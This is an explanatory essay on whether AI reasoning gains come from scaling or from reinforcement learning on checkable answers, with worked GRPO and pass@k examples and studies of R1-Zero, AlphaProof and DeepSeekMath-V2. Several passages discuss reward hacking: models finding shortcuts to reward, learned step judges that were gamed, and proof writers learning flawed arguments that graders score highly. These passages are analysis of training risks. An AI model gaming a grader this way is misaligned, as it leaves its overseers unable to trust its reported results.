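# Where gains in AI reasoning come from: scaling existing methods or new ways of training

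## What counts as scaling, and what counts as a new training method?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in writing out a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Since 2024, reasoning models have quickly become very good at mathematics. In 2021, OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, tested a model on grade-school word problems. The model scored 55%, while children between nine and twelve scored 60%, according to a column in Mint in October 2026. By then, OpenAI had published several hundred AI-written papers on open problems in mathematics.

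Some people who follow the field attribute gains in AI reasoning to scaling: larger models, more text, more computation, and much more time spent on each problem. Others credit a new kind of training, in which a model attempts problems and a computer checks the answers. The two are hard to separate because the new training is applied to a model that is already large, and developers are now scaling up that training too.

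### How a reasoning model is made

Most companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI has released the data, code and intermediate versions of its whole Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This makes Olmo 3 convenient to study.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the broadest stage. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar material. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text, including a proof, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to work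 on a problem for long.

Mid-training continues the same task as pre-training on a narrower selection of text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with a large share of mathematics and code and some worked reasoning included to prepare the model for later stages. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study on synthetic arithmetic problems, describes mid-training as a bridge between pre-training on broad text and the reward-driven training that follows.

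The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each training example holds a question, a worked solution and a final answer, and the model learns to reproduce the solution token by token. In the notation of *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), training raises the sum of log π(tᵢ | x, t₍<ᵢ₎), the log-probability of each token of the expert's text given the question and the tokens before it. The expert is often another model, and the procedure is then called distillation. The Olmo team also adds a round of preference tuning at this stage, on pairs of better and worse answers.

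The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a verifier checks whether the answer is correct. The verifier can be an answer key, a test suite for code, another model, or a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Training raises the expected reward, in effect by making the tokens chosen in successful attempts more likely. The basic objective does not score the reasoning, so any reasoning that leads to a correct answer gets the same reward.

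Models are commonly trained by imitation first and then by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes this order in two well-known Chinese model families, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, with R1 going through the sequence twice. The stages are not always distinct, though. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses reinforcement learning earlier, in mid-training, and applies it to ordinary pretraining text, where the model practises thinking before it predicts the next passage.

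### How it is run

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model spends on each answer. The simplest way to increase it is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. Another is to have it attempt the same problem several times. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's first reasoning model, o1, averaged 74% with one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question American high-school math competition. It scored 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o scored 12%.

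Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt therefore has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. A person or program still has to identify the correct attempt, which is much easier for a proof that software can check than for an essay.

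A developer can also run several copies of a model at once. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes five or six effort settings for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and an "Ultra" mode that uses four subagents to work faster. These methods let a model keep searching, checking and retrying on one problem for far longer than a person would.

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025 and, unlike OpenAI, published its training method. Raschka's *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* (2026) reports that by October 2026 almost all current models either were reasoning models or had a reasoning mode. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though OpenAI was measuring its own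 systems.

### Three things that "new" can mean

Someone who credits a new training method may mean that models now learn from a new signal. SFT rewards resemblance to a worked solution, whereas RLVR rewards a correct answer. Developers were already using reinforcement learning on language models by 2022, but they rewarded answers that human raters preferred. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the new signal goes alone by taking a base model, skipping SFT, and rewarding only correct answers and adherence to a simple format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. It had no human-written solutions to imitate at that stage, but its pretraining had included plenty of human mathematics, and the team concluded that base models already hold "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". On that reading, RLVR is largely elicitation,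 meaning that it makes a model reliably use an ability it already has.

"New" can also mean using compute at a new stage. OpenAI's announcement plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning and, separately, against the compute used while answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both plots. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, treats the second relation as a new set of scaling laws, which let a developer get better decisions by using more compute at answer time. This can be called new because no flagship product had offered that option before, and it can be called scaling because the gains come from adding compute.

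Some projects use more of a known training method without changing the method itself. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs (the processors used for such training) and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extension used about 4,700 GPU-days, compared with roughly 40,700 for pretraining the same model. According to Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI*, Microsoft has built a system for reinforcement learning runs that last weeks or months on thousands of GPUs, and is applying it to a base model with three trillion parameters.

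Some advances fit none of these descriptions. *DAPO* (2025) started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. DeepSeek's unmodified learning algorithm brought that model to 30% on the 2024 AIME, and five small changes raised the score to 50%. The base model and the kind of reward stayed the same, and the run needed half the training steps of DeepSeek's own experiment on that base. This is better engineering of a known method, and classing it as "method" or "scaling" is a matter of taste. I would call it method, since the compute did not grow.

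Whether RLVR counts as new depends on which years one compares. In 2024 it was a new training signal. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, still presents it as a final stage adopted from another recent recipe, Tülu 3. By 2026 it was routine, and developers were competing on how much of it they could run. Large-scale reinforcement learning is therefore the obvious difference between GPT-4o and o1. A reasoning model from early 2025 and one from late 2026 both use it, and they differ mostly in how much reinforcement learning they use, their size, and refinements to existing methods.

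Older work on pretraining shows the same dependence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) divides the improvement between pairs of models into a part due to scale and a part due to better algorithms and data. Algorithms and data account for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, and about 5% from a 2018 model built on the modern "transformer" design to GPT-2 in 2019. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the algorithmic efficiency of one sequence of increasingly large models against two older designs. Efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against one design and does not grow at all against the other.

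### What "mainly" could mean

Scaling and new training methods interact, so fixing the years does not settle how much each contributed. In an invented example, a small model and a large one take the same test before and after RLVR.

| | Without RLVR | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 | 40 |
| Large model | 30 | 70 |

The field has gone from 20 to 70, a gain of 50 points. If we add scale first, the score rises from 20 to 30, and adding RLVR then raises it to 70, so scale accounts for 10 points and RLVR for 40. If we add RLVR first, the score rises from 20 to 40, and adding scale then raises it to 70, so RLVR accounts for 20 points and scale for 30. The same four scores can therefore be used to credit the gain mainly to RLVR or mainly to scale, depending on which we add first.

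Scale alone adds 10 points and RLVR alone adds 20, but together they add 50. The extra 20 points appear only when both are present, so whichever is added second is credited with them. Averaging over the two orders gives scale 20 points and RLVR 30. Economists call this the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. It is fair in a precise sense, and the shares always sum to the total. But it splits the shared 20 points equally by convention, and no experiment found that half of them belong to scale.

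Researchers still use this rule. Ho and colleagues applied it to language-model pretraining between 2012 and 2023 and attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. Their estimate excludes everything that happens after pretraining. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the same rule to image recognition and attributed about 71% of the gains between two well-known models to algorithms.

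DeepSeek's results offer a rough real counterpart to the invented table. DeepSeek ran its reinforcement-only recipe on two base models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and its own with 671 billion. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists their resulting scores on the 2024 AIME as 47.0 and 71.0, though the current version of the DeepSeek paper gives 77.9 for the larger model. Before reinforcement learning, the larger base scored 15.6, and *DAPO* reports a score near zero for the smaller one. The better base therefore scores about 16 points higher without reinforcement learning and 24 points higher with it, or 31 using the later figure. This fits the finding in *Ring-Zero* (Zhou, 2026) that scaling this kind of training to a trillion parameters made it more sample-efficient and raised the ceiling on performance.

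I would not rely on the exact numbers. The two base models come from different companies and differ in data as well as size, and the score of 47 reflects how well people could run the recipe in early 2025. The survey lists a later method that scores 60.4 from the same 32-billion-parameter base, and a Qwen model of that size that scored 72.6 after SFT on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of its own. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) puts the training set for the Qwen students at about 800,000 samples, and notes DeepSeek's report that distillation beat its attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement. The 72.6 is hard to classify as a gain from scaling or from a new training method, because the student learned by imitating a teacher whose skill came from reinforcement learning on a very large base.

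Causes can also overlap instead of reinforcing each other. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of pretraining improvements one at a time and multiplied the reductions in compute, which came to a factor of 21.7. When they applied the improvements together, they measured a factor of 7.9. *DAPO* has a milder version of the problem. It adds its five changes in a fixed order and measures the 8-point gain from the last one with the other four already in place, so the results don't show what that change would have added if it had come first.

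Ideally, we would have a full table for the systems that matter. Ho and colleagues describe a case elsewhere in computer science where researchers came close to having one. To compare progress in hardware with progress in SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a logical formula, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran new solvers on twenty-year-old machines and old solvers on new machines. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. Outsiders can attempt something similar with Olmo 3 because its base models and training data are public, though the largest model has only 32 billion parameters. They can't do this with the leading commercial systems. OpenAI's announcement of o1 compares it with GPT-4o without naming o1's base model, and the company withheld the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

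This leaves two questions, and answering one may not answer the other. The first is what caused the gains over a stated period, explicitly counting the part that scaling and new training methods produced together. The second is whether anyone without access to the laboratory could know the answer to the first.

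## How does training on checkable answers work, and how much human data does it need?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a rule for updating a model's parameters based on whether its answers are correct. One widely used rule is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still starts from the same formula and a rule-based verifier to train models to call software tools while they do mathematics.

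### One training step

The training program picks a problem and has the model attempt it several times. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. A verifier then gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. From these rewards GRPO computes an "advantage" for each attempt, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

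advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts lie 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (A program that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

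The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of correct attempts more probable and those of wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a false start in a correct solution is reinforced and a sound step in a failed one is discouraged. This is crude, but over many problems useful steps should appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

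Two safeguards keep a single batch from changing the model too much. For each token, the program computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once that ratio passes a set limit in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. The original version also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. Some later recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025), drop the penalty so that the model can explore more freely.

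GRPO was attractive mainly because it needs less compute than the older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but came close to it after careful tuning. The original version of GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*, scored attempts with a learned reward model instead of the 0-or-1 check. Training with it raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

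### Why the model must sometimes succeed

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly 0, so the model learns nothing from the answers. The same happens when all eight succeed.

A problem is therefore useful for training only while the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one correct attempt. With groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the figure is 15%, and with groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it is 47%. If each attempt has a one in ten thousand chance, only about one group of 16 in 625 contains a success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often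 use far more attempts per problem with GRPO than with older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing attempts within the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice that in the two-out-of-eight example. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a simpler form that only subtracts the mean, which gives the two cases closer advantages of +0.94 and +0.75. Developers disagree about which form is better. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) presents three popular variants as different treatments of this standard deviation. DAPO's treatment is to replace groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed with newly sampled ones, and this change brought the 8-point gain.

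RLVR thus depends on the model already being able to solve a problem at least occasionally. During training, practice on easier problems may help the model solve harder ones. Researchers disagree about whether enough rounds of this can build an ability that the base model lacked.

### How little human data can be enough

R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning, so it learned entirely from its own attempts. It made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. As training went on, its responses grew much longer and it reviewed its own work more often, although DeepSeek didn't reward either habit directly. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length both jumped at that point.

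R1-Zero may have already seen solutions written by other AI systems before this training. DeepSeek says that it added no synthetic text to the base model's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. As a check, it ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. The trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions. So the method can work without leaked reasoning from models like o1, though the score was far below R1-Zero's 77.9%.

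The choice of base model also mattered. DeepSeek first tried two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both became repetitive as their responses got longer. DeepSeek attributes this to the models' limited capacity, but Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger, so specialised mathematical pretraining may partly compensate for small size.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, cut the training set to a single problem. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained heavily on mathematics. They first trained it on 1,209 problems and ranked these by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied during the run. Then they went back to the original model, chose one problem, and copied it 128 times to fill each batch, with eight attempts per copy.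 Training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a 500-problem test, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on all 1,209 problems.

Another problem that worked about as well asks for the wind's speed, given its pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually gets every step right except the last, finding the cube root of 2048. The root is about 12.7, but the answer key has 12.8, and the untrained model gives 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts. At that rate, about four in ten groups of eight attempts contain at least one answer that matches the key, which is plenty for GRPO to learn from.

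Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately. Twelve of the problems raised its MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never produced the listed answer to these two, because one had a wrong answer in the key and the other was too hard. The GRPO formula predicts smaller gains from such problems, but with almost no rewards there should have been hardly any gain at all.

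Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. When the researchers removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output more, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. They suggest that for some problems the gain may come mainly from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, and they attribute a similarly large part of the gain from the full problem set to this. Other researchers have found something similar with deliberately meaningless rewards. The gains were also much smaller on a model from another family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem, and to 19.8% after training on 1,209.

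The experiment does show that computation can substitute for a large problem set. The model made more than a million attempts at the sail problem before it began to overfit, meaning its reasoning on that problem turned into gibberish. Its accuracy on the problem approached 100% within the first 100 steps, and from then on most groups of attempts contained only successes. Improvement on the tests continued for more than a thousand steps with the extra term that rewarded varied output, but mostly stopped at around step 150 without it.

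*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed human-written problems from the reinforcement learning stage. One model both writes the problems and solves them. It builds each problem from a short program, an input, and the program's output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the code and checks the answers, so nobody has to write an answer key.

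In this setup, a model could set itself trivial or impossible problems. To prevent this, the researchers have the model attempt each new problem several times and base its reward for setting the problem on how often it succeeds. The reward is 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate, so a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This rule pushes the model towards problems at the edge of its ability, which are also the ones that GRPO-style training can use.

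Although the models practised only on code, the average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code. Averaged over coding and mathematics, the system scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models that had also trained without worked solutions but had used tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Larger models gained more, with overall improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

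"Zero data" is a misleading name for this, because the Qwen models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining, and people designed the three types of problem. Zhao and colleagues showed that a pretrained model can keep improving without a human problem set, at least at these sizes and for the length of their runs. Predicting the output of short programs also seems unlikely to teach a model much unfamiliar mathematics, so the gains in mathematics probably come from better use of what it already knew.

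AlphaProof, a system that Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, worked on a far larger scale and wrote complete proofs in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, often several per problem. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Its learning method was closer to that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, than to GRPO, and it searched over possible next steps.

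The translations didn't have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem was usually still a definite statement that AlphaProof could practise on. This let DeepMind turn each human problem into many training problems, with no written solutions needed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days for each one it solved, far longer than the contestants had.

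### What people still supply

All four projects began with a network that had already learned from human text or code. They differ in what they needed after that.

| | Human-written problems | What checks the answers | Human solutions after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Tens of thousands or more | Answer keys and code tests | None |
| One-example training | One, chosen from 1,209 | One entry in an answer key | None |
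| Absolute Zero | None | Python | None |
| AlphaProof | About a million, expanded to 80 million | Lean | Proofs from a formal library |

Most of the human data is used in pretraining. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, several million times as much text as the mathematics problems in the reinforcement learning set, which number 26,000 and average 122 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens. The DeepSeek team credits pretraining with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. RLVR needs few human examples because pretraining has already used an enormous number of them.

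"Pure reinforcement learning" also uses more problems than the name might suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, as well as mathematics problems from regional contests to international olympiads. The total, including mathematics, is about 80,000. The true number may be higher, because the paper describes R1-Zero's training run as 1.6 passes through the data, which at 32 problems a step would require about 208,000 problems.

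Answer keys take work too, especially for code. DeepSeek collected more than 7,000 problems from two programming contest sites that don't publish their test cases. It had an earlier model write programs to generate new tests, then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that caught real mistakes. So the automatic check relied on many earlier attempts at the same problems.

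Worked solutions are the easiest input to reduce. DeepSeek did train R1, the version it released as a product, on a few thousand starter solutions before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero generated the original reasoning, human annotators rewrote some of it in a more natural style, a language model copied that style for the rest, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read. The starter solutions made the model worse at mathematics at first, and the intermediate version scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Further training brought the final R1 to 79.8%, so the starter solutions contributed little, if anything, to its final score on that test.

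Similar evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained a model to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial reports refer to the same fact. They started with 10,000 human-written explanations. Using only 1,000, or corrupting a quarter of the explanations, made almost no difference. Explanations from a language model that was told what steps to follow worked about as well as ten times as many human ones. But these results may not carry over to mathematics, because the same procedure solves every case of the financial task. Pang and colleagues contrast it with mathematical problem solving, where each problem may need a different strategy.

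Someone also has to design the verifier, and a poor design can spoil the training. If a model can get the reward without doing the task, training will reinforce whatever shortcut it finds, which is known as reward hacking. To avoid this, DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models on reasoning problems. It did use them to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, since there is no answer key for those goals. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer training on those rewards risked reward hacking.

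Systems that write formal proofs also depend on mathematics that people have already formalized. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, contains definitions and proved theorems from many areas of mathematics, written largely by volunteers. AlphaProof learned from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib before it began reinforcement learning, and it could use the library's theorems in its own proofs. Formal training is harder in areas where nobody has formalized the basic definitions.

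### Proofs with no short answer to check

Most research mathematics requires a proof, which can't be checked against an answer key. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it was difficult to tell whether they were correct. Rewarding the final answer is a poor substitute for checking the proof, since it ignores the reasoning.

One possible remedy is to reward individual steps. DeepSeek tried this in 2024 for *DeepSeekMath*, using a learned model to score each step. It tried again for R1 but gave up. The team found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and it reported that using a learned model to judge steps led to reward hacking.

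Lean solves the problem of judging proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, it establishes the formal statement, barring a bug in Lean or a loophole in how the developers run it. The reward is 0 or 1, as it is for a numerical answer, but a proof earns a 1 only if every step is valid. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the person who asked the question intended. A mismatch mattered little for AlphaProof's practice problems, but it matters a great deal when someone claims to have proved a famous conjecture. Formal proofs are also usually longer and more tedious to write than ordinary ones, and there are far fewer of them to learn from.

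The alternative is to train a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. For DeepSeekMath-V2, described in November 2025, DeepSeek collected about 17,500 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the attempts as 0, ½ or 1. It trained a grading model to reproduce those scores. A grader can give the right score while reporting faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek trained another model to check that the faults were real. The grader then supplied the rewards for training a model to write proofs. DeepSeek also rewarded this model for assessing its own work accurately, which encouraged it to find and fix mistakes before submitting a proof.

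As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder for the grader to catch. DeepSeek therefore graded each new proof many times and treated a fault as real if repeated checks confirmed it. It then trained the grader on the results, which entirely replaced human scores in the last rounds. With a large amount of computation per problem, the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

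This brings back the learned rewards that DeepSeek avoided in R1-Zero, along with their main risk. A proof writer trained against a grader may learn to produce flawed arguments that the grader scores highly. Repeated grading doesn't help if every pass misses the same kind of error. The olympiad result is good evidence that this risk was manageable for contest problems, whose solutions run to a few pages. A research paper may be much longer and use results that few people know well, so human experts would find it harder to supply the initial scores.

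An experimental OpenAI model also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI announced the result that July, four months before DeepSeek described its system. It said that the model worked within the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access, and that three former medallists had graded the proofs. Its researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time, and mentioned new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify.

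OpenAI published the proofs but no technical report on the training. The new techniques could include a proof grader like DeepSeek's, but the announcement doesn't confirm this or give figures for the human-graded proofs, worked solutions or computation used. DeepSeekMath-V2 reached the same score with a documented method, but OpenAI's model may have used a different one.

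## Does this training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

A model trained with RLVR solves more problems on its first attempt than the base model it came from. It may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now succeed reliably on problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Researchers have tried to tell these possibilities apart by giving the base model many more attempts.

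### Counting success over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy figure, since each problem then counts as solved if any attempt is correct and as unsolved otherwise. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt is wrong. Suppose a model makes ten attempts and one is correct. For k = 5 there are 252 possible sets, and 126 of them contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 0.1 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ instead gives 0.41. Estimates made this way are too low on average, while the estimator above is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value.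 The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Two invented problems show how a trained model can win at one attempt and lose at many.

| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The base model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model never solves problem B. The curves can cross even if training hasn't completely removed an ability. If the trained model solved problem B once in a thousand attempts, it would score only 0.61 at k = 256. But with 4,600 attempts, it would have a 99% chance of solving problem B.

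### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on a wide range of public models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared these with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR and no supervised fine-tuning. The six tests ranged from grade-school word problems to the 2024 AIME. Most models got 128 attempts per problem on the easier tests and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC23, another set of school contest problems.

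The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also tested two RLVR models known for high AIME scores, including the one from *DAPO*. These began nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME, but their base models eventually overtook them too. The pattern was similar in programming and in mathematics problems with diagrams, although the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

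The base and trained models could also solve mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed and missed four that its starting model solved.

Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled the base model's own more probable responses. They conclude that every line of reasoning in the trained model was already present in the base model. The measurement covered two AIME problems with 16 responses from each model, which is a small sample for such a broad claim.

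Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained the Qwen math model to imitate R1's solutions, and the distilled model clearly beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues explain that a student can learn ways of reasoning from a stronger teacher, whereas RLVR can only reinforce what the model itself writes.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others.

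| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, the model was more than twice as accurate on its first attempt, while the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts had fallen by less than a percentage point. Models trained with five other algorithms solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of problems within 256 attempts, and all six trained models slightly beat the base model on MATH500. The gain in reliability is therefore much clearer than any loss in the range of problems the model can solve, at least early in training. The loss grew later, but by then the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems almost 29 times, so some of the decline may come from overfitting.

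### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@k on this test may therefore partly reflect lucky guesses, which are more likely for a base model because its answers vary more.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On the grade-school test, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without any reasoning. The base model had a sound solution to five of six hard problems, with a seventh unclear, and the trained model had one to four of six. So the base model can solve some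 hard problems through sound reasoning, but six problems are too few to show how much lucky guesses raise the overall curve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used the same estimator, with c as the number of such attempts, to compare Qwen2.5-32B with the *DAPO* model trained from it, using up to 1,024 attempts. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed well ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data predates that contest.

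The gap was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model needed only a few attempts to produce a proper solution. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training set containing only math problems with whole-number answers.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each one several times. The trained model scored well even when a solution had to pass every judgment, and Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the hardest verdicts themselves. But repeated judging doesn't catch errors that the judge always misses. The judge may also be more likely to pass reasoning that spells out each step, which could favour the trained model.

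Wen and colleagues also give a proof that GRPO encourages sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. If α is greater than β, sound attempts do better than average, and in a large group their expected advantage is

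(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p = 0.2, sound attempts get an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when a faulty shortcut gives the right answer more often than sound reasoning does. The proof also requires p to be above zero, so it is compatible with the view that RLVR makes existing ability more reliable. When Wen and colleagues repeated the *DAPO* training, the model soon answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

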